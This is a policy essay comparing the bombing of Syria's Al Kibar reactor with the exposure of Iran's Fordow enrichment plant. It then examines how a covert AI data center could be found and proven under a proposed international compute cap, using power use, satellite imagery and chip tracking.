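President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, objecting that its main limits would expire within 15 years, its inspection rules were too weak, and it ignored the armed groups Iran supported abroad. Iran kept to the terms for Fordow for another eighteen months. In November 2019 it resumed feeding uranium into the centrifuges there, within days of announcing that it would.

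After that, enrichment at Fordow went well beyond what it had been before the deal. Iran resumed enriching to 20 percent there in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent in November 2022. In early 2023 inspectors took samples that contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, which Iran blamed on an unintended fluctuation. CSIS's *Three Things Will Determine Iran’s Nuclear Future* treats the finding as unconfirmed. A few particles do not show that Iran had collected a usable amount at that level, but they do show why it was worth having inspectors in the building.

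Iran had also replaced many of the old machines. CSIS counted six cascades of IR-1 centrifuges and ten of the more advanced IR-6 in June 2025. If each IR-6 cascade held about 170 machines and each machine did 5 SWU a year (a typical outside estimate), the ten IR-6 cascades could have turned 60 percent uranium into a bomb's worth of weapon-grade material in about five days. The plant planned in 2009 would have needed six to eight months to make that much from Natanz's 3.5 percent uranium.

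The IAEA (2024) reports that Grossi, its director general, visited Fordow in November 2024, when the site was still under regular inspection. The agency knew much less about the rest of the program. Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring in 2021 and had removed the last of the surveillance equipment by June 2022. Asked in 2023 whether Iran might have diverted centrifuges, Grossi said, "We don't know." Schiff cites an Iran Watch estimate that if Iran secretly made 10 percent more centrifuges than it installed at declared sites, it would have more than 1,300 advanced machines unaccounted for.

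### The bombing and the loss of access

Israel did little damage to Fordow in the first days of its campaign in June 2025, because the halls are an estimated 80 to 110 meters underground and Israel had no bomb that could reach them. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound GBU-57 bombs on the site. Schiff writes that the loss of power, the shock waves and collapsing structures probably destroyed the running centrifuges. Iranian officials later said the country had stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, but the Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent had probably survived. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, satellite images showed no sign of restoration work at Fordow in July 2026.

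Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA after the strikes, and inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026. The IAEA (2026) says it has lost track of the nuclear material at those sites, including about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is enough for ten significant quantities.

Iran argues that the United States, as a member of the Board, would learn what the inspectors found and could use it to choose targets. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran also points to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. The fear is reasonable in wartime, but it doesn't explain why Iran hasn't reported what happened to the uranium, which it could do in general terms without revealing a location. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi has said no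 technical obstacle prevents a visit.

The agency has tried asking for less. In a report on 13 November, it encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" toward inspections but said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It is still pressing for access to the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 war. Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was targeted in the war.

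A US-Iranian memorandum of June 2026 gave negotiators 60 days to reach a nuclear deal, but they failed to. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, so the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Both countries had voted to censure Iran over Fordow in November 2009. The UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended have been back in force since 2025, but they have not gotten the inspectors in.

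### Years of limits, or a postponed bombing?

Defenders of the deal can argue that exposing Fordow led to years of inspected limits, which ended because the United States left the deal. In a statement reproduced by The Iran Primer, Obama said that the deal had rolled back Iran's nuclear program as a whole, after years of work to build a coalition for sanctions. Fordow's record fits this argument well. Iran had meant to keep the plant secret, but it enriched all of the uranium there under safeguards. It limited enrichment to 5 percent when the interim agreement required that, stopped enriching there when the deal required it, and resumed only after the United States had left.

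It is unclear how much of this the disclosure itself achieved. The deal's limits took effect more than six years after the announcement in Pittsburgh. In that time Iran finished the plant and enriched uranium to 20 percent, while the United States and Europe imposed much harsher sanctions of their own, including a European embargo on Iranian oil in 2012. Exposure brought in the inspectors almost at once, but the limits took years of economic pressure and a concession to let Iran enrich uranium at all, which the Security Council had refused since 2006.

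The opposing view is that exposure let Iran turn a secret plant into a legal one, and that the United States only postponed bombing it. In 2009 Fordow had no centrifuges. The Board asked Iran to stop construction, but six years later the six powers signed an agreement that let Iran keep the site with over a thousand centrifuges inside. The limits would have expired in about 2031 even if Trump had stayed in the agreement. Iran restarted the plant quickly in 2019, which shows how little the deal had changed it physically. If the negotiators had insisted that Iran strip both halls and fill the tunnels, Iran would have had to start again somewhere else, though it might well have refused to sign.

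"Legal" is too strong a word for the years before 2016, when all of Iran's enrichment at Fordow violated Security Council orders. And a delay of almost 16 years is a considerable result if the alternative was to bomb a half-built plant and then watch for its replacement. But the critics are right that the delay depended on Iran's continued consent, and that the plant was far more capable when the Americans bombed it than when they exposed it.

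It is also uncertain whether the bombing will prove more lasting. Since 2020, Iran has been digging at Pickaxe Mountain, a suspected enrichment site south of Natanz that is deeper than Fordow. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier point. The IAEA has never inspected the site.

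## Which response worked better, and how far can the two be compared?

Bombing stopped Al Kibar permanently, and exposure got inspectors into Fordow within five weeks, but neither result shows what the same response would have achieved in the other country. Israel faced a nearly finished reactor that eight aircraft could destroy and Syria could not easily replace. When the United States, Britain and France exposed Fordow, it was an unfinished plant inside a mountain, and Iran already had thousands of centrifuges elsewhere.

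### How the facilities differed

| Factor | Al Kibar, September 2007 | Fordow, September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of facility | Reactor for making plutonium | Plant for enriching uranium |
| Closeness to use | Weeks or months | At least several months; no centrifuges yet |
| Vulnerability to attack | High: one building above ground | Low: halls an estimated 80 to 110 meters underground |
| Other sites in the program | A few supporting sites, no second reactor | Natanz, Isfahan, Arak and centrifuge workshops |
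| Who held the intelligence | Israel and the United States; Israel controlled the photographs | The United States, Britain and France, which agreed to share it |
| Risk of retaliation | Syrian missiles, a war with Hezbollah | Attacks on oil shipping and on American forces in Iraq |
| Willingness to admit inspectors | Untested before the attack | High: inspectors already visited Natanz about once a month |

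The White House preferred to expose the facility both times. Bush wanted to take Al Kibar to the IAEA, and Obama took Fordow there two years later. Al Kibar ended differently because Israel refused to wait and could destroy the building without American help. Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow's halls, and until 2011 the US Air Force had not received the one it eventually used there. A failed attack would also have hurt the attacker. *The Begin Doctrine*, a paper from the Israeli research institute INSS, lists embarrassment and casualties among the risks of attacking a reactor, and cites the prestige the United States lost when it failed to rescue its hostages in Iran in 1980.

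Iran's program also had more parts. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq and Syria each had one main chokepoint when Israel attacked them. An attacker would probably have had to destroy six sites to set Iran back significantly. In September 2009, a strike on Fordow alone would have wrecked tunnels and pipes but no centrifuges.

An attacker can also safely wait longer to bomb an enrichment plant than a reactor. Soon after a reactor starts, bombing it risks spreading radiation, whereas the main danger from bombing an enrichment plant is toxic gas. The United States could therefore expose Fordow in 2009 and still bomb it in 2025. Israel might have lost the chance to attack Al Kibar if it had agreed to expose the site and diplomacy had failed.

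Hibbs (2011), in *Syria's Nuclear Transgressions*, gives another reason why Israel and the United States did not tell the IAEA about the Syrian reactor. They feared that Syria would learn of the agency's interest and declare the reactor, which would have made bombing it much harder to justify. Iran did almost exactly this with its letter about Fordow. The three governments that exposed Fordow could accept that outcome because they wanted inspectors inside, whereas Israel wanted the Syrian reactor destroyed.

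Iran could have done more damage in retaliation than Syria. Fuhrmann mentions the risk that it would close the Strait of Hormuz, and Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, warned that it might intervene in Iraq. But fear of retaliation may explain less than one would expect. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their statistical tests did not support the idea that retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways.

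A history of violent conflict was one of the strongest predictors. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replication studies, records that another team reran the analysis and got the same estimate of this effect, nearly three times its standard error. The team used the original data and code, so it confirmed the calculation but did not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and classified their cases.

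The finding fits 2007 well, since Israel had fought several wars with Syria and the United States had fought none. Still, leaders sometimes cite the likely backlash. Bush wrote that bombing a sovereign country without warning would "create severe blowback". Fuhrmann reports that India held back from attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation.

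Governments may mostly attack the programs they fear most, rather than those that bombing is most likely to stop. If so, the record of past attacks reflects which programs were attacked as well as how well bombing works. The same is true of the record of exposure, because governments may expose a program when they have no good way to attack it.

### Results on five goals

| Goal | Bombing Al Kibar | Exposing Fordow |
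|---|---|---|
| Stopping the facility | Success: the reactor never ran | Mostly failure: Iran finished the plant and used it |
| Learning the truth | Poor: confirmation took 19 years | Good on the plant's function, poor on its purpose |
| Finding the rest of the program | Poor until Assad fell | Partial, and worse after 2021 |
| Persuading other states | Weak: 17 of 34 votes at the IAEA in 2011 | Stronger: 25 of 34 votes in 2009 |
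| Keeping the inspection system in use | Poor: Israel bypassed it | Good until the attacks of 2025 |

Bombing stopped Al Kibar far more effectively than disclosure stopped Fordow. In the 16 years between the disclosure and the American attack, Iran went only about six years without enriching uranium at Fordow. It was still finishing the plant for the first two of those years, and the 2015 deal halted enrichment there for the rest.

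The gap between one month and 19 years overstates how well exposure worked for learning the truth, because inspectors never established why Iran had built Fordow. The delay in Syria was also partly political. According to Hibbs, many IAEA members saw no urgency once the reactor was gone. The United States, Israel and European governments hoped to draw Syria away from its alliance with Iran, and in 2009 Obama restrained officials who wanted to press harder. The bombing had destroyed much of the evidence and left other governments with less reason to look for the rest.

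Neither response revealed the rest of the program. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) reports that the IAEA closed its Syrian investigation but still could not resolve its questions about undeclared sites in Iran. This is weak evidence in favor of bombing, because a new Syrian government supplied the answers. In Iran, exposure led to regular inspections of one more site and, for a few years, monitoring of centrifuge workshops, but Iran still built the enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen.

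The IAEA votes on Fordow and Syria are hard to compare. Reporting Syria to the Security Council in 2011 was a more serious step than the 2009 resolution on Fordow. Hibbs writes that as late as March 2011, several European allies of the United States had thought even a milder resolution on Syria premature. Russia and China supported the Fordow resolution and opposed reporting Syria, but they also voted against reporting Iran in 2026. Their votes seem to depend at least as much on the penalty and the politics of the day as on how the evidence reached them.

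Fordow's own history allows a closer comparison, because other governments first exposed the plant and later bombed it. Like the attack on Al Kibar, the 2025 attack stopped the facility and left inspectors unable to see what had happened to the nuclear material. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss renewed inspections while the American president threatens further attacks. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks on Iran's 440.9 kg.

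This comparison is also flawed, because the 2025 attack was part of a war against Iran's whole program and Iran had already reduced its cooperation in 2021. But the comparison makes it harder to blame the long uncertainty in Syria on Assad alone, because a government that has just been bombed has good reason to hide what is left, whether or not it meant to build a weapon.

### Attacks on other nuclear programs

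*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found evidence that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi facilities escaped damage partly because the United States did not know about them. An enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah survived largely intact, and American cruise missiles hit it two years later.

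Al Kibar is one of the study's 16 cases, and only a handful of the others happened outside a war, so the study provides little independent evidence on whether the Syrian strike worked. Its more useful finding is that the successful attacks came long before the target could build a bomb, when the attacker's justification under international law is weakest. Olmert and Bush disagreed over this problem in 2007.

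### Did bombing Osirak make Iraq more dangerous?

Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981 is the most closely studied precedent. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the French-supplied research reactor before it began operating. Supporters of the attack credit it with preventing Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War.

Whether that is true depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Reiter collected estimates that differ by a factor of 25. Dividing the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg by each estimate gives the time Iraq would have needed:

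| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the attack | 25 kg | 4 months |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. French technicians were always at the reactor, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, workers would have had to move heavy uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Reiter argues that somebody would have noticed and that France would then have stopped supplying fuel. Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could have blocked visits or blacked out the cameras, as it had done before, using the war as an excuse. But the extra fuel consumption would still have been hard to explain to the French.

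*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) is a new history of Iraq's nuclear program based on Iraqi sources, including interviews with its scientists. She concludes that the attack on Osirak triggered a secret nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was nearly able to build a weapon ten years later.

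In Reiter's account, three months after the attack Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that IAEA inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their factories. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more.

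Tamsett replies that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. He argues that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder, so the dispute is mainly about what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived. Reiter thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 in that case either, because its scientists had not solved the problems of designing a warhead.

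The attack may not have caused all of the growth, because Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which gave Saddam another reason to want nuclear weapons. Some evidence suggests that in December 1979 he had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but it comes from Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom several people familiar with the program accused of exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer's claim that the attack created the program is much stronger if Saddam gave no such order, since otherwise the attack enlarged an existing effort.

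Osirak is a limited guide to Al Kibar because the 1981 attack moved Iraq's nuclear work out of inspectors' sight, whereas Al Kibar was already hidden and had no foreign supplier watching over its fuel. Al Kibar's gas-cooled graphite reactor was also better suited to weapons than Osirak. Iraq had first asked France for a reactor of that type, but France refused. Fordow in 2025 is the closer parallel to Osirak, because the attackers bombed a plant that inspectors were visiting regularly.

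### Why didn't Syria rebuild?

No one has found evidence that Syria started another reactor after 2007, which is the best reply to the argument that bombing drives a country to try harder. Braut-Hegghammer's own theory allows for this. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, especially if foreign suppliers become reluctant. One partway to making its own nuclear material could give up or become more determined. A country that can already make the material may speed up.

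Syria only partly fits the first group. The uranium that inspectors found in 2026 shows that Syria could make reactor fuel at home, but it had depended on North Korea for the reactor. That dependence may be why the bombing worked so well, since a country that has bought its most important facility cannot replace it as easily as one that has learned to build it.

It is also unclear how long Syria's restraint would have lasted. Al Kibar took about six years to build, so a replacement started right after the attack would have been ready in about 2013. The civil war that broke out in 2011 would probably have stopped the work. According to Al Majalla, American officials said in April 2008 that North Korean help had continued after the attack, but did not say what it was for. Syria also kept the uranium, perhaps to preserve the option of building another reactor, or perhaps only to hide evidence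 of the first.

The policy brief also warned that a successful strike can give other countries a false sense of security. That happened in Syria, where governments lost interest while tonnes of finished fuel was stored behind a wall.

Iran belongs in the last of Braut-Hegghammer's groups, since it could enrich its own uranium by the time she wrote. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes the gamble from Iran's side, where being close to a bomb might deter enemies or provoke them to attack first. It did not deter Israel or the United States from attacking in 2025. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the attack has made Iran more likely to build a weapon, because they don't know where its enriched uranium is.

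### If Al Kibar had survived

The Islamic State took most of Deir ez-Zor province in the summer of 2014 and held the area around Al Kibar until 2017. Defenders of the Israeli attack often say it prevented the group from capturing a nuclear reactor.

By then the reactor could have produced more than three significant quantities of plutonium. If it had started at the end of 2007, it would have used up a full core by early 2012, two years before the Islamic State arrived.

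The group could hardly have made a bomb from this plutonium. It would have been either at a reprocessing plant somewhere else or in the spent fuel, which is radioactive enough to kill people who handle it without shielding. The more plausible dangers were that the group would threaten to scatter the fuel with explosives, or that fighting would damage the building. Such an explosion or damage could have contaminated the Euphrates.

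However, for this to happen, several other things would have had to go wrong first. Israel and the United States would have had to leave the reactor alone for seven years. The civil war would have had to follow the same course, even though Assad might by then have had plutonium for a bomb and foreign governments might have intervened to secure it. He would also have had to give up the site without removing the fuel. In reality, his government kept its unused fuel out of the Islamic State's hands, though unused fuel is much easier to move and hide than spent fuel.

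The reactor's location is still a strong reason to be glad that it was gone by 2014. It is a weaker reason to prefer bombing to exposure, because a successful ultimatum in 2007 would have removed the same danger. It also could not have guided the decision at the time, since the Islamic State did not yet control any territory in Syria.

### If Bush had exposed the reactor first

Olmert expected Syria to stall until the reactor was running, and Fordow's timetable suggests that he had reason to worry. Inspectors reached Fordow 31 days after the public announcement, and the Board passed a resolution after 63 days, but Iran kept building afterwards. If Bush had exposed Al Kibar on 13 July 2007, the day he called Olmert, then at the same pace inspectors would have reached the site on 13 August and the Board would have passed a resolution on 14 September. Al Majalla reports that Israeli military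 intelligence thought it had about two months before the reactor started. If those two months began around the time of the call, the Board would have voted at about the time the reactor was expected to start.

The uranium found in 2026 makes this fear more reasonable than it seemed in 2007 to many Americans, who could hope that a lack of fuel would delay the reactor. But it is unclear whether all the fuel rods were ready by the summer of 2007.

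But stalling would have been harder with inspectors in the building. They would have noticed workers loading about 50 tonnes of fuel, and the United States could have attacked as soon as the first rod went in. If Syria had refused to let them in, Bush would have had some of the public justification he lacked. The plan could still have failed if Syria had loaded the reactor before the inspectors came, or had declared it as a civilian project and accepted safeguards. In that second case, inspectors could have warned the world if Syria diverted plutonium, but no foreign supplier could have cut off the fuel, whereas France could have done so at Osirak.

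The outcome would have depended largely on whether Assad believed the American threat. Bush could have taken Syria's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2005 as a sign that Assad would give in again, though the CIA's analysts concluded the opposite.

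## How would finding and proving a hidden data center differ from the nuclear cases?

No compute cap is in force today, so a government that secretly builds an AI data center isn't violating one. Under a cap, analysts would probably find a very large hidden data center more easily than a plant like Fordow, because the data center would use hundreds of times as much electricity. But they would have more trouble proving what its chips had computed, because computing leaves nothing in a building that inspectors can sample.

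### What states would have to declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for training above 10²² FLOP.

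Any linked group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and researchers measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips, with their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

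*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking only uses that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months, which would exempt smaller users. Owners would declare their large clusters and what they use them for.

The register in the draft treaty covers chips rather than buildings, so a state could build an empty hall with a large power supply without registering it. The old version of Code 3.1 left a similar gap. A government that exposed a data center at the stage Fordow had reached in 2009 would be accusing its owner over a building with no chips in it.

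The level of the cap determines how large a site inspectors must be able to find. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion FLOP per second at the precision the draft treaty uses. If training achieves 40 percent of that, the treaty's limit takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds per day) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them set a limit on training, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

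| Limit on training | Proposals | Time to reach it with 100,000 H100s | With 10,000 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |

Inspectors could concentrate on giant sites under the highest limit, but under the lowest they would have to worry about any building that could hold 1,000 chips.

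### Signs of a large data center

Independent researchers already find and measure data centers from public information. The research institute Epoch AI maps them using satellite images, building permits and company statements, as its *Methodology* explains. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation around a large building. A warehouse may be just as big, but it has loading bays for trucks instead.

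Cooling is the most useful clue because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. If analysts can estimate how much heat the cooling equipment removes, they can work out roughly how much power the chips draw and how much computing they can do. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

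The method is usually less exact than that. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. The estimates can also be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

Construction is easier to follow than operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements. The company said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steelwork did not appear close to completion until August. Images taken before the roof goes on can also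 show how the owner has laid out the floor for server racks.

The same study describes a violation discovered from the air. xAI, the AI company that runs the Colossus data center in Memphis, had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and an October satellite image showed 12. An inspectorate could check other outdoor equipment this way, but it could not count chips from above.

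Heat may become easier to see directly. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that takes thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. These images might show whether a finished data hall is running, which ordinary images rarely do.

Analysts can also look for purchases and for people who know about the site. A large site needs builders, electricians and operators, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, which need little new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A human source seems to have revealed what Fordow was after analysts could not tell from satellite images.

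*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests building a database for AI similar to the IAEA's database of public information about nuclear activities. The agency's software collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check what it finds. Independent researchers could build the AI version without any government's permission.

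Most of these methods work best when someone already knows roughly where to look. Epoch AI found Amazon's data centers in Mississippi after a newspaper named the county, and recognized them because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. American analysts had a similar problem in Syria, where they found the building at Al Kibar but could not tell what it was.

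Epoch AI, a small group using public sources, estimates that its map covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. A year earlier its figure was 15 percent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But most of the sites on the map are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits, and a state that was breaking a treaty would not release that information.

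### How much power would it need?

A standard server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then at least 20 percent for cooling and electrical losses. For 100,000 chips, this gives:

100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 174,000 kW, or 174 MW

This figure is the peak, and a less efficient site might need 200 MW. As a check against a real site, Colossus has 200,000 chips and a planned supply of about 300 MW, or 150 MW per 100,000 chips. That 150 MW is six times the heat that the reactor at Al Kibar would have produced.

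Centrifuges need far less. Allowing 100 watts for each of the 3,000 early machines planned for Fordow gives:

3,000 × 100 W = 300,000 W, or 0.3 MW

The allowance is generous. If each machine produces 0.8 to 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year, it comes to about 1,000 kWh per SWU, roughly 20 times what a modern commercial plant uses. Even at 200 watts each, the roughly 2,700 mostly newer machines at Fordow in June 2025 would have needed only about 0.5 MW.

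A data center with 100,000 chips draws around 500 times as much power as the original design for Fordow. But 1,000 H100s could break the strictest proposed cap in a month using about 1.7 MW. That is only six times Fordow's power, and many ordinary factories use more.

Newer chips make the difference smaller still. Each one draws more power than an H100 but does much more computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site had 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW in September 2026, before counting cooling. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. The power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 119 MW to 44 MW in two years. If Google keeps all its current chips, the ones it adds will need about 22 MW per 100,000 H100-equivalents.

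At that efficiency, a 10 MW site could hold about 45,000 H100-equivalents and perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a week. High power use will remain a good sign of the very largest sites, but the amount of computing a state could fit below any given power level is growing quickly.

### Searching for sites or following the chips

Researchers broadly agree that the largest sites, which Scher and colleagues put at more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, are hard to hide. They disagree about how small a site a search could find, and so about how much an agreement should depend on searches.

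Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can identify data centers only above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Above that size, a data center usually needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1 MW data center can use the same cooling units as a hospital or hotel.

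Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program tried to recognize known data centers in satellite images. It identified every one above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that a determined state might hide larger ones.

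Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret sites. Their main reason is that developers can increasingly spread one training run over several places, so even a cluster of 5,000 chips could matter. Such a cluster draws about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They also point out that more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to work other than AI. A search for data centers would therefore turn up many that the agreement did not cover.

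Chips are easier to track than centrifuges because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to print them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that an inspectorate would have to watch. Iran, by contrast, learned to build its own centrifuges, and when inspectors lost access to the workshops in 2021, nobody outside Iran could be sure how many it had.

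Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about finding sites. They describe six separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect any large violation. One layer is the work of national intelligence agencies, and the others rely on features inside chips, devices attached to them, whistleblowers and interviews. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, so their hope depends little on the method that Scher and Thiergart doubt. They also warn that a cheating state will choose whichever route inspectors watch least well. Excellent monitoring of declared sites would then achieve little if the state could easily build an undeclared one.

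Chip tracking works best for chips that have not yet left the factory, but millions would already be in use when a treaty began. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, though the untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners.

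The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips if they worked together. At that rate, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million would still be missing. The group says in *additional research for plan a* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

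No inspectorate for AI exists, so none has caught a state hiding a cluster. The nearest cases involve American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and newer H200s. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, the size of cluster that worries Scher and Thiergart.

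Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China. They could prove the crime from the sales, without finding the building where the chips ended up or learning what anyone computed with them. The case supports the argument for following chips, but an inspectorate would want to know where the 5,000 chips were, and a smuggling conviction does not necessarily establish that.

### From a building to a violation

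Baker and colleagues warn that analysts who have found a data center may still know little about how its owner uses it. How much that matters depends on what the inspectorate has to prove. Under the draft treaty, keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site is itself a violation. Inspectors who got inside could prove the violation by counting the chips, and could compare the serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records. They would not need to know whether the chips had ever been switched on, just as Syria had to declare its reactor even though it never ran.

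The draft also avoids the kind of argument over intentions that governments never settled at Fordow, because it presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. But the inspectorate would still have to show that the forbidden training took place, and its evidence would be much weaker than the IAEA's.

| Evidence | In the nuclear cases | At a hidden data center |
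|---|---|---|
| Photographs of the interior | Showed parts that only a reactor needs | Could show the type and number of chips, but not their work |
| Physical samples | Uranium particles survived demolition in Syria and revealed enrichment levels in Iran | No equivalent for computing |
| Inventory | Inspectors weigh and measure nuclear material | Inspectors could count chips |
| Documents | Iran's archive revealed Fordow's original purpose | Logs could show a training run, if they survived |

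The closest parallel is the inventory Krawec proposes, an itemized list of the hardware in each data center, like the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. An inventory can reveal missing uranium because the accounts no longer balance, but it wouldn't reveal an illegal training run, because the chips are still in their racks afterward and look the same as before.

Interior photographs of a data center would also be harder to tie to a place. Analysts could match details in the Al Kibar pictures to satellite images, but rows of standard servers in a windowless hall look much the same anywhere. A photograph of a legible serial number might be more useful than many general views of the hall.

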